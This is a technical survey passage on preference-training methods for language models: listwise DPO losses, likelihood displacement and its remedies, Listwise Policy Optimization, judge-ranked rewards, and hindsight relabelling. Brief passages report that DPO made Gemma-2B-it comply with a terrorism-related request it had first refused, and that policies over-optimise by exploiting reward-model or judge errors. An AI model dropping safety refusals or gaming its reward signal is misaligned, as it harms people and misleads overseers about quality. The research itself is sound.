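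## How ranked lists affect the stability of training

One argument for training on lists is that each update averages over more responses, so random errors should cancel out and training should be steadier. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, derive a formula that shows when this works. Call the weight with which an update raises or lowers a response's log-probability the push on that response. For a group of G responses, the variance of the update's random part is proportional to

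(1/G) × (average squared push).

If the pushes stay the same size, going from two responses to eight cuts this variance to a quarter. The real reduction will usually be smaller, because the formula assumes that different responses pull the model's parameters in unrelated directions, and responses to one prompt often share much of their wording. Longer lists also mean fewer prompts per batch, and the choice of prompts adds its own noise. A batch of 64 responses covers 32 prompts as pairs but only eight as lists of eight.

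Averaging also does not correct errors that all the updates share. If a loss tends to lower the probability of good responses, a longer list won't fix this.

### How strongly a ranking pushes each response

At each step of the full-ranking likelihood, the gradient pushes the chosen response up and pushes every remaining response down in proportion to its probability of being chosen. For the response in position i, the total push on its implicit score s is

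push_i = 1 − [p_1(i) + p_2(i) + … + p_i(i)],

where p_k(i) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_K)) is the probability of picking response i at step k.

Suppose eight responses have equal scores. The best one takes part only in the first choice, where its probability is 1/8, so its push is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The worst takes part in all eight, so its push is 1 − (1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2 + 1) = −1.718. The table compares these pushes with those of two other losses. The best-only loss, which *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses, is the multinomial logit loss with k = 1.

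| Position | Full ranking | All pairs | Best only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 2.5 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 1.5 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 0.115 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 6 | −0.218 | −1.5 | −0.125 |
| 7 | −0.718 | −2.5 | −0.125 |
| 8 | −1.718 | −3.5 | −0.125 |

A developer can rescale any column by changing the learning rate, so only the proportions within a column matter. The all-pairs loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically and puts 44% of the total downward push on the worst response. The full-ranking loss puts 65% there, and its imbalance between top and bottom grows with the length of the list. The push on the best response never exceeds 1, while the push on the worst is −1.08 with four responses, −1.72 with eight and −2.38 with sixteen.

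The full-ranking loss uses only each response's position, so it pushes the worst of eight responses down about twice as hard as it pushes the best one up, however small the difference in quality. Such a strong push makes sense if the worst response tells a tenant to unscrew a valve with the heating on. It makes less sense if all eight responses are correct and safe, and the last one merely takes six steps instead of five. Even then, the push fades only once the last response has become much less likely relative to the other seven. LambdaLoss would give such small differences little weight, but it needs labels that show how small they are.

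### Why good responses can become less likely

The pushes in each column add up to zero because all three losses depend only on differences between scores. Lowering all eight scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so training can make all eight responses less likely and shift probability to unranked ones. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when training makes the preferred response less likely.

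The cause is that responses share the model's parameters. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and g_r the same for the rejected response. A small DPO update changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|².

In a toy model with two parameters, let the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities be g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (2, 1). The chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one's by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap widens by 2 and the loss falls, but both responses become less likely. In a list, a response's overlap with each of the others is weighted by how strongly the loss pushes that other response up or down. Under the full-ranking loss, the best response is therefore most at risk from a last-placed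 response that resembles it, such as a near miss.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect on pairs by training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26.35 on average and that of chosen responses by 11.90, which makes a chosen response about 150,000 times less likely. The gap between the two grew by 14.45, so training was going well by the measure DPO optimizes. The outputs that were already most likely under the model became even more likely.

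DPO can undo safety training by moving probability away from refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case, reported by Razin and colleagues, in which Google's Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training.

Interference between training examples may add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment with 64 prompts in which the model was first updated on one pair at a time. Each update made the chosen response and others with a similar meaning more likely, made the rejected one less likely, and barely affected unrelated responses. When updates from many pairs accumulated, they affected related responses in other pairs, which the paper proposes as one cause of displacement. Putting more responses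 into each update may therefore average out label noise while increasing this interference.

#### Remedies

Mouiche and Bahi propose reducing the push on a rejected response once it is already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies its log-ratio in the DPO loss by

gate = σ(50 · (p − 0.10)),

where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At p = 0.2 the gate is 0.99, so training proceeds almost as usual. At p = 0.05 it is 0.08, and the push nearly stops.

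They compared it with four earlier remedies. Extended fine-tuning adds more supervised training before DPO. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair. IPO trains toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the implicit scores to fixed targets. The table shows how log-probabilities and the gap between chosen and rejected responses changed from the start of preference training.

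| Method | Chosen | Unrelated responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

The two methods with the largest gaps did severe damage elsewhere, so the gap is a poor guide to whether training is going well. Gate-DPO did best at protecting chosen and unrelated responses, but Cal-DPO came close without a gate. Adding the gate to the other losses also helped, and the gate improved the chosen responses' probabilities on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

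As another remedy, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in each pair were, and dropped the pairs that scored as most problematic. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, this filtering can work better than adding a supervised training term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reformulates DPO as two nested optimisation problems.

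All this work concerns pairs, and Mouiche and Bahi tested their gate only on pairs. The gate should be easy to extend to lists, since a developer could compute one for each response, and it would matter most for the last response under the full-ranking loss. Filtering is harder to extend because dropping a near miss from a list of eight also discards its comparisons with the six responses that may not resemble it.

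### Fixed lists and fresh lists

Displacement is a particular danger with fixed lists, which labellers rank once and training then reuses. As the policy changes, it may almost never generate some of the listed responses. The loss keeps lowering their probability anyway, and Mouiche and Bahi found that doing this to already unlikely responses did the most damage. With fresh lists, the policy samples new responses before each round of updates. Responses it has learned to avoid rarely appear in these lists, so the loss mostly stops lowering their probability.

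Fresh lists bring a different risk, because a reward model or judge has to assess each new response and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) studied this risk in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They show that SimPO, the DPO variant that needs no reference model, corresponds to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from a reference model. SimPO works reliably on fixed pairs, so they tested whether the corresponding online method would too.

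Training on fresh lists without a reference model was often unstable. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon over-optimised, raising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. RLHF with the usual KL penalty remained stable at that rate. The smallest and largest models trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at a rate 20 times lower than 10⁻⁶. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result for the middle size may be chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that fixed data, together with SimPO's target gap, limit how far the policy can stray. If so, a reference model matters more when developers switch to fresh lists.

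### Listwise Policy Optimization

GRPO already trains on fresh lists, using a reward for each response instead of a ranking. *Listwise Policy Optimization* shows that GRPO and similar methods implicitly move the policy towards a target distribution over the sampled group. Its method, LPO, computes this target explicitly and trains the policy to match it.

1. Give each response a share of the group, P_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)). Here s_k is the log of the response's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, averaged over its tokens. All the shares start at 1/K.
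2. Compute the target shares, w_k = exp(R_k/τ) / (exp(R_1/τ) + … + exp(R_K/τ)), where R_k is the reward. A smaller τ makes the target favour the best responses more strongly. GRPO implicitly sets τ to the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. Project the policy onto the target by reducing the KL divergence between the two sets of shares.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so LPO has two versions. The forward version minimises the sum of w_k · log(w_k/P_k), which becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to any response that the target includes. This helps keep the output varied. The forward version's push on each response is w_k − P_k. The reverse version swaps w and P in the sum.

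In the radiator example, response A has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0. The standard deviation is 0.433, so the target gives A a share of exp(2.31) / (exp(2.31) + 3) = 0.77 and the others 0.077 each. All the shares start at 0.25, so the forward version pushes A up by 0.52 and each of the others down by 0.17. If A's share had reached 0.6, the pushes would have shrunk to 0.17 and 0.06, and at the target they would be zero. GRPO keeps the same adjusted rewards for as long as it reuses the batch, and relies on clipping, which limits how much each token's probability may change, to stop the model from moving too far.

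In practice, LPO moves only part of the way to the target in each round. The experiments also usually made only two updates per batch and clipped changes in token probabilities at about 20%, a limit that would let A's share rise from 0.25 to roughly 0.33.

For the first update on a batch, the reverse version's gradient is identical to GRPO's. With only one update per batch, the two training curves were practically indistinguishable. The forward version differs from GRPO even on the first update, but with right-or-wrong rewards the only difference in that update is how much weight each prompt gets. Relative to a prompt with seven right answers out of eight, a prompt with one gets about five times as much weight as it does under GRPO. Some of the forward version's advantage may therefore come from concentrating on hard problems.

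The experiments sampled eight responses per prompt and used the same τ for each method and its LPO counterpart. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward instead.

| Model and baseline | Baseline | LPO, forward | LPO, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
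| Qwen3-1.7B, Dr.GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dr.GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

The forward version won every comparison, though by only 0.4 points in one case. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it took 70 steps to reach the best accuracy that GRPO achieved in 200. Its lead over GRPO was largest with small groups.

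LPO also had smaller and steadier gradients than GRPO, and its responses stayed more varied. The smaller gradients are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the forward version is designed to give less weight to groups of mostly right answers, and these become more common as the policy improves. Results on tests outside mathematics were mixed. Qwen3-8B scored higher on ARC with LPO than with GRPO (38.4% against 33.4%), but lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (53.5% against 56.0%).

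The most direct test of whether averaging over more responses steadies training is an ablation that kept the same sampled responses and target shares, but trained the policy on each response separately, raising its log-probability in proportion to w_k. In the radiator example, this would raise the probability of all four responses, including the dangerous one. Training became unstable and accuracy dropped severely. Having many responses in an update was therefore not enough to keep training stable. Raising the probability of some responses also had to lower that of others.

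### Turning a judge's ranking into rewards

GRPO and LPO need a reward for every response. For open-ended tasks a judge model can supply one, but its scores often bunch together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example in which six of the eight responses in a group score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. GRPO's adjusted rewards would be 0.47 for each response scoring 0.8, −0.28 for the one scoring 0.6 and −2.56 for the one scoring 0, so the update would mostly push down the one bad response. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if all eight scores were equal, the judge would contribute nothing to the ordering.

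Several methods from 2026 have the judge rank the group instead. A simple conversion, which Liu and colleagues used in their 2025 work on cycles, spaces the rewards evenly from 1 for the best response to −1 for the worst:

reward = 1 − 2 · (number of better responses) / (G − 1).

These rewards are proportional to the values in the all-pairs column of the table of pushes, so the first update resembles all-pairs DPO on a fresh list. *Follow the Winners* (2026) instead derives the Plackett-Luce likelihood from a reinforcement learning objective, which would bring back the stronger push on the worst response.

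Ranks limit the influence of one extreme score and separate responses that a coarse scale leaves tied. But they create differences where none may exist. In the example above, the six responses that scored 0.8 would get rewards from 1 down to −0.43, and training would make the two with negative rewards less likely. A group of eight nearly identical responses would produce as strong an update as a group with clear differences in quality. Evenly spaced rewards also did worse than actual scores in the Diffusion LAIR experiment on images.

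*RankBuffer* (2026) reports the clearest gains for text. Ranking every group from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the method stores a few ranked responses to each prompt. The judge places each new response among the stored ones, then compares new responses with each other only when they fall in the same interval. With GRPO and a larger Qwen3 model as the judge, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3 over four chat and writing benchmarks when trained on ranks, compared with 53.1 when trained on raw scores. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval, where ranks raised the score from 72.7 to 82.8. The same judge also graded all four benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning that judge's preferences.

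When the method gave responses in the same interval equal ranks, the average fell to 54.3, which suggests that the finer distinctions were useful. Updating the stored responses during training raised the average by 2.3 points when they initially came from the Nectar dataset but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the policy, though differences this small are harder to trust.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the judge compare responses in pairs, and they reward each response by its number of wins. Using win counts instead of the judge's probability of preferring a response raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.8% to 41.3% and the Arena-Hard score from 8.0% to 11.2%. They argue that win counts also reflect how much better one response is than another. This is true only if the judge's comparisons are inconsistent, because a consistent judge always gives a group of eight responses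 counts of 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, however large or small the differences between them. *RankBuffer* nearly matched the version of this method that compares the sampled responses with one another, while using less than half as many judge tokens, and it outperformed the raw-score methods.

#### Separating ranks from larger updates

Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of ranks better, because the two methods they compare, GRPO and GOPO, use the same reward model. GOPO replaces GRPO's adjusted rewards with ranks evenly spaced from 2 to −2. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen3-8B policies trained with GOPO won 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat, averaged over eight points in training and three sampling temperatures. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Its advantage did not always last. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rates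 on summaries were between 49% and 54% at the end of training.

Some of GOPO's speed may come from its larger advantage values. Spacing ranks from 2 to −2 makes the average squared advantage 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)) times as large as GRPO's, or 1.71 times with eight responses. By the formula at the start of this section, this raises the noise by the same factor. The larger values also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moved away from the reference model faster. They compare runs at the same number of training steps, not at the same distance from the reference model. Rescaling the ranks to GRPO's standard deviation would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks themselves.

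#### When ranks contradict a reliable check

Ranks look most useful for right-or-wrong tasks when every response in a group is right, since GRPO otherwise learns nothing from that group. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that late in training fewer than 40% of prompts still produced both right and wrong answers. Their method adds a rank-based bonus of up to 0.1 to the correctness reward.

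Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and their bonuses are 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. GRPO rescales these to 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35, so the policy would learn to avoid the last response even though it is correct. Niu and colleagues therefore limit both the downward push on any correct response and the upward push on any incorrect one to 0.001.

With these limits, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics from GRPO's 53.4% to 55.4%, and on logic puzzles from 12.5% to 24.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 62.9% to 65.9% on mathematics and from 54.3% to 64.8% on logic puzzles. The ranking also puts shorter correct answers first, so these gains do not come from the reward model's preferences alone.

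Their writing experiments tested the effect of using ranks separately from the effect of ranking quality. Converting existing reward models' scores into ranks raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Using a new reward model, trained to rank several responses together, raised the score to 81.3. The new reward model also had different training data, so its list format may not explain the whole gain, but changing the reward model clearly mattered more than converting its scores into ranks.

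## Rewriting the prompt to match the response

The methods described so far keep the prompt fixed and compare responses to it. If every response fails, a ranking can identify the least bad one, but the training data still contains no example of success. Relabelling creates one by changing the prompt to a request that a response already satisfies. The idea comes from robotics, and language tasks only partly meet the conditions under which it works there.

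### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained robots that received a reward only for complete success. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this beyond the fact that the shot missed. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so it can also serve as a successful example of hitting the spot it reached.

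Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a goal, such as a position on a table, and let the policy try to move an object there. The policy takes the goal as an input.
2. Store each step of the attempt with the original goal and its reward, which is −1 while the object is away from the goal and 0 when it is there.
3. Pick a position that the object did reach, store the same steps again with this position as the goal, and recompute the rewards.
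4. Train on both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy picks but not what those actions do. A push that moved a box 10 centimetres would have moved it just as far if the robot had been aiming somewhere else. The learning algorithm also has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions it would not have chosen for the new goal. The robots' algorithm estimates how much reward follows each action, so it can learn where a push leads without assuming that the push was a good choice. Finally, it must be easy to find a goal that the outcome satisfies. For a robot moving a box, that goal is the position the box reached.

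A toy problem shows how much relabelling can help. The learner sees a row of bits, flips one at a time, and has to reach a randomly chosen target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so the learner would almost never reach the target by chance. Relabelling raised the longest row it could solve from 13 bits to 50.

In the robot experiments, a simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Relabelling also helped when every attempt had the same goal, so practice at reaching other places improved the arm's performance on that goal. The best new goals were positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, and the worst were positions drawn from the whole of training. Using more than eight relabelled copies for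 each original hurt performance, because too little of the data then concerned the goals that the robot had been given.

### Four premises for language

Applying the same method to a language model means treating the prompt as the goal and the response as the attempt. The argument for doing this depends on four premises, and the radiator responses show how each can fail.

1. **The achieved instruction is a legitimate request.** Response D has the tenant unscrew the valve completely with the heating on. An instruction that matched it would ask for dangerous advice.
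2. **The response is a good answer to it.** Response C never says when to close the valve. It remains a bad answer after the step limit is removed, because the limit was not what it got wrong.
3. **People would plausibly ask it.** Many people would ask for numbered steps, which B provides. Few would ask for exactly eight.
4. **Learning it helps with the original request.** Training on B under its new prompt doesn't teach the five-step limit, and might make eight steps seem normal.

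The first three premises hold almost automatically in the robot tasks, because any position on the table is a legitimate goal, the simulator measures where the box is, and the new goals lie on the same table as the old ones. The experiment with a single goal supports the fourth. In language tasks, each premise needs its own evidence.

Relabelling is harder when the goal is expressed in language, because someone has to infer from the response which instruction it achieved. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) was an early method that trained a model to write instructions for an agent in BabyAI, a simple simulated world. The model learned from the agent's successes which instruction goes with which final state, then wrote new instructions for the agent's failures. An expert doesn't have to relabel each attempt, but the model can't learn until the agent has had some successes.

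*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) describes the same process with a teacher who looks at each response and names the instruction that fits it best. It defines the ideal response to an instruction as the one the teacher would be most likely to label with that instruction. The definition is precise, but the teacher's mistakes affect which responses count as ideal. A teacher who didn't notice the missing step in C could label it with the original radiator request, and C would then count as a good answer.

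The fourth premise depends partly on how the model learns from the relabelled data. Language models usually learn to imitate the data, whereas the robots' algorithm estimated the reward that each action leads to. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating relabelled experience does not necessarily improve a policy, and that a simple change to the method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

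Imitating relabelled attempts can make a policy worse. Suppose a robot's hard push moves a box to a far mark 90% of the time and its gentle push does so 30% of the time. The robot already pushes hard whenever someone asks for the far mark and gently whenever someone asks for a near mark. If the two requests are equally common, 45% of all attempts are hard pushes that reach the far mark and 15% are gentle pushes that reach it. A policy that imitates every attempt relabelled "far mark" will therefore push gently a quarter of the time when asked for the far mark, and its success rate on that request will fall from 90% to 75%.

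This can happen when the achieved instruction concerns something uncertain, such as whether the tenant managed to bleed the radiator, but not with B's step count, which is fixed once the text is written. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found that, in goal-reaching tasks, hindsight experience replay did worse when combined with imitation of every relabelled action than it did alone, and did best when the imitation was more selective.

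Some uses of relabelling don't need the fourth premise. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* observes that most earlier work on relabelling with language aimed to broaden the range of instructions a policy can follow. The premise matters when the aim is to improve the policy on a request it still fails.

### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, brought hindsight relabelling to the training of language models. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, alternates between sampling responses and training on them:

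1. Put the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" before each question and sample answers from the model.
2. Compare the final answers with the known correct ones.
3. Where the answer is wrong, change the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
4. Train the model to produce each answer from its (possibly new) instruction, then sample again.

When the model is in use, it always receives the first instruction.

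Besides ordinary imitation, the training includes a contrastive loss, which makes each answer more likely under its own instruction and question than under the others in the batch. Suppose there are only two alternatives, a request for a correct answer and a request for a wrong one. If a wrong answer is equally likely under both, the contrastive loss is log 2 = 0.69. If it becomes 20 times less likely under the request for a correct answer, the loss falls to 0.05. Training on wrong answers can therefore directly improve the model's responses to requests for correct ones.

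The tests used FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model, on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. The main baseline, Final-Answer RL, used the same settings but discarded the wrong answers. Average accuracy was 27% for the untrained model, 35% with PPO, 56% with Final-Answer RL, 64% with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers and 68% with relabelling.

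The comparison with Final-Answer RL best isolates the value of learning from failures. Three of the 12 tasks account for about three-quarters of relabelling's lead. Two of these involve tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. With five objects, the untrained model was right 15.6% of the time. Final-Answer RL left this unchanged, while relabelling raised it to 61.2%. A method that also uses wrong answers has an obvious advantage when there are so few correct ones to imitate. On the other nine tasks, the average lead was only 4 points.

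The results were also sensitive to details of the training. Without label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages overconfidence, accuracy on one logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. On the seven-object swapping task, a smaller model reached 68.3% and the larger one only 42.6%. The large lead over PPO deserves little weight because the PPO baseline updated only two of the model's layers. Zhang and colleagues tested removing several components but not the contrastive loss, so their experiments don't show whether contrast or imitation made the failures useful.

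"Generate a wrong answer" barely counts as an achieved instruction, because it labels the response as wrong without describing what the response did, and almost nobody would ask for it. The method therefore does without the third premise and relies on contrast for the fourth. Each failure also provides little information. If all seven options in a multiple-choice question seem equally likely, learning the right one provides 2.8 bits of information, while learning that one option is wrong provides 0.2.

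### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put several responses and their verdicts into one text. A training example might contain the radiator prompt, the words "a bad answer is", response D, the words "a good answer is", and response A. The model learns to predict the responses but not the verdicts. Response D and its verdict come before A in the text, so the model can learn how the two responses differ. After training, the prompt ends with "a good answer is", and the model writes a response to match.

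The two responses in a pair are often similar, so the model could learn to copy the earlier one. To discourage this, training randomly hides up to 5% of the preceding tokens. Training also includes some ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

The same format can also represent a ranking. The text could present the radiator responses from worst to best, D, C, B, A, with a verdict before each. The verdicts could even record that C is only slightly worse than B, which a Plackett-Luce ranking can't do. But if each response has 200 tokens, the model must read 600 tokens of worse answers before it predicts the best one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that long chains increase the compute needed for training. Their data consisted of pairs, so the experiments don't show whether longer rankings help.

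They trained models with about 6 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions, then hired 75 people to compare the models' outputs with those of other methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won, averaged over the criteria; the rest were ties. Conditional fine-tuning, one of the methods in the table, gives the model one response at a time with its verdict.

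| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The comparison with conditional fine-tuning suggests that training on two responses together helps, since both methods learn from good and bad responses. The detailed wording of the verdicts mattered less. When people compared versions with and without it, they rated the two as tied in 74% of comparisons, preferred the detailed version in 15%, and preferred the other in 11%. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

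Liu and colleagues describe Hindsight Instruction Relabeling as a special case of their method, with only one response in the chain. Both methods have a weakness in how they relabel, because a verdict such as "bad" doesn't record what a response achieved. B, the overlong answer, and D, the dangerous one, could therefore carry the same label.

### Replaying failures with fewer constraints

Later work went back to describing what the response had achieved. *Replay Failures as Successes* addresses prompts with many constraints by deleting the ones that a response failed to meet. If a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one half the time, independently of the others, only one response in 32 would meet all five, and six samples would include a complete success for just 17% of such prompts. Rewarding the share of constraints met would give the policy more to learn from, but two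 responses that failed in quite different ways could then get the same reward.

The method samples six responses per prompt and chooses two failures to replay. It favours responses the policy was uncertain about early in training, and those that meet most of the constraints later. Each replayed response earns a reward of 1 under the rewritten prompt and 0 under the original. For example, B earns 0 with the five-step limit and 1 without it. The two prompts differ only in that limit, so the policy can learn which constraint caused the failure even though the reward is always 0 or 1.

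The experiments tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on seven instruction-following benchmarks. Replay scored highest in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On IFBench, where responses must obey unusual constraints, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 26.2% to 35.8%, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of constraints met. Replaying randomly chosen failures gave 33.7%, so replay and the choice of failures each contributed about half of the 4.2-point lead over reinforcement learning. The split was similar for the other two models on IFBench.

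Scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by less than 3 points, so the training did not seem to damage other abilities. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether responses met constraints such as style in both training and evaluation, which may have inflated some of the scores. This matters less for benchmarks whose constraints a program can check.

### Bidirectional Preference Synthesis

Deleting a constraint produces a prompt that the response satisfies, but other responses may satisfy it better. Without the step limit, A is still at least as good an answer as B. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, look for a prompt under which the failed response is the better of the two. For B, this could be a request for exactly eight numbered steps. The training data then include both judgements:

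- Original prompt, with a limit of five steps: A is better than B.
- Achieved prompt, asking for eight steps: B is better than A.

The first is a forward pair and the second a reverse pair. Because the prompts differ, ordinary DPO can train on both.

Adding the reverse pair to the DPO loss rewards the policy for distinguishing between the two prompts. Let m be the implicit score of A minus that of B. If the policy ignored the difference between the prompts, m would be the same under both, and the two losses would add up to log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m)). This sum is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39 and the policy has learned nothing. The total loss can fall further only if the policy learns to prefer A under one prompt and B under the other. With forward pairs alone, the policy could reduce the loss by making answers like B less likely under every prompt.

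#### How the pairs are made

The team started with 2,000 prompts containing constraints that a program can check. The student, a small model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote three responses to each prompt. The teacher was a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

1. The program counts how many constraints each response meets. Of the 6,000 responses, 3,420 met some but not all, and 2,428 of those met at least half.
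2. For a failed response, the teacher writes a hint about what to fix, and the student tries again. If the new response meets every constraint, it becomes the better response in a forward pair.
3. The teacher summarises what the failed response did accomplish and decides whether it is suitable for a reverse pair. It has to be coherent, safe, true and complete.
4. The teacher writes an achieved prompt that stands on its own. The prompt has to replace the broken constraints with ones that the response meets, and can't simply drop them or ask for a copy of the response.
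5. A separate judge, also run on Gemini, checks that the failed response satisfies the new prompt and that the corrected response is clearly worse under it.

B would qualify under these rules, C would fail for being incomplete, and D for being unsafe. The process produced 1,443 forward pairs and 282 reverse pairs. Only 316 candidates reached the final check, and 89% passed. The strict filters help keep the first two premises true, but as a result fewer than one in twenty of the original responses have a reverse pair.

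In one published example that passed the filters, the original prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock. It required an answer in Ukrainian with a specified first word and a postscript. The student instead described Russia as the largest country by area. The achieved prompt asks for the largest country, which makes the response correct. It also asks for a reply that begins with the English greeting "Grandfather," and ends with "Postscript: emotion". The request is legitimate, but people would rarely make it.

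More than half of the achieved prompts concerned only format or structure, and only about 4% concerned a change of subject like this one. In a blind audit of 200 examples, half of them written with a different teacher, human annotators agreed with the reverse preference in 99% of cases and found 91% of the prompts natural. These results are good evidence for the second premise but weaker evidence for the third, because a prompt can read naturally even if hardly anyone would write it.

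#### Preferences under the achieved prompt

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 146 new examples built in the same way. Under the original prompts, the implicit scores ranked the corrected response higher almost every time, with or without reverse pairs in the training data. Under the achieved prompts, the model trained only on forward pairs ranked the failed response higher in 6.8% of cases, although it was now the better answer. Adding the reverse pairs raised this to 62.3%. For a second set of examples, written with Kimi K2.6 as the teacher, the figure rose from 9.3% to 61.6%, and runs with three random seeds gave similar results.

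Implicit scores are relative to the reference model, so the 6.8% means that forward-only training made the failed response relatively less likely in 93% of cases where it was the right answer. The model may still write the right response in some of those cases, because the reference model may have strongly favoured it to begin with.

Reverse pairs seem mainly to have cancelled this side effect. The average score gap under the achieved prompts went from −0.349 to 0.011, which is almost no change from the starting model. Even on the 282 examples used in training, the right response scored higher only 76% of the time.

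#### Effects on instruction following

Two controls test why the reverse pairs help. One shuffles the achieved prompts among the examples, so each reverse pair has a prompt unrelated to its responses. The other, mechanical reversal, alters the broken constraints in the original prompt without first working out what the response achieved. The table shows average scores after 100 training steps. Multi-IF tests how well models follow instructions given over three turns of conversation, in eight languages.

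| Benchmark | Starting model | Forward pairs only | Shuffled prompts | Mechanical reversal | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

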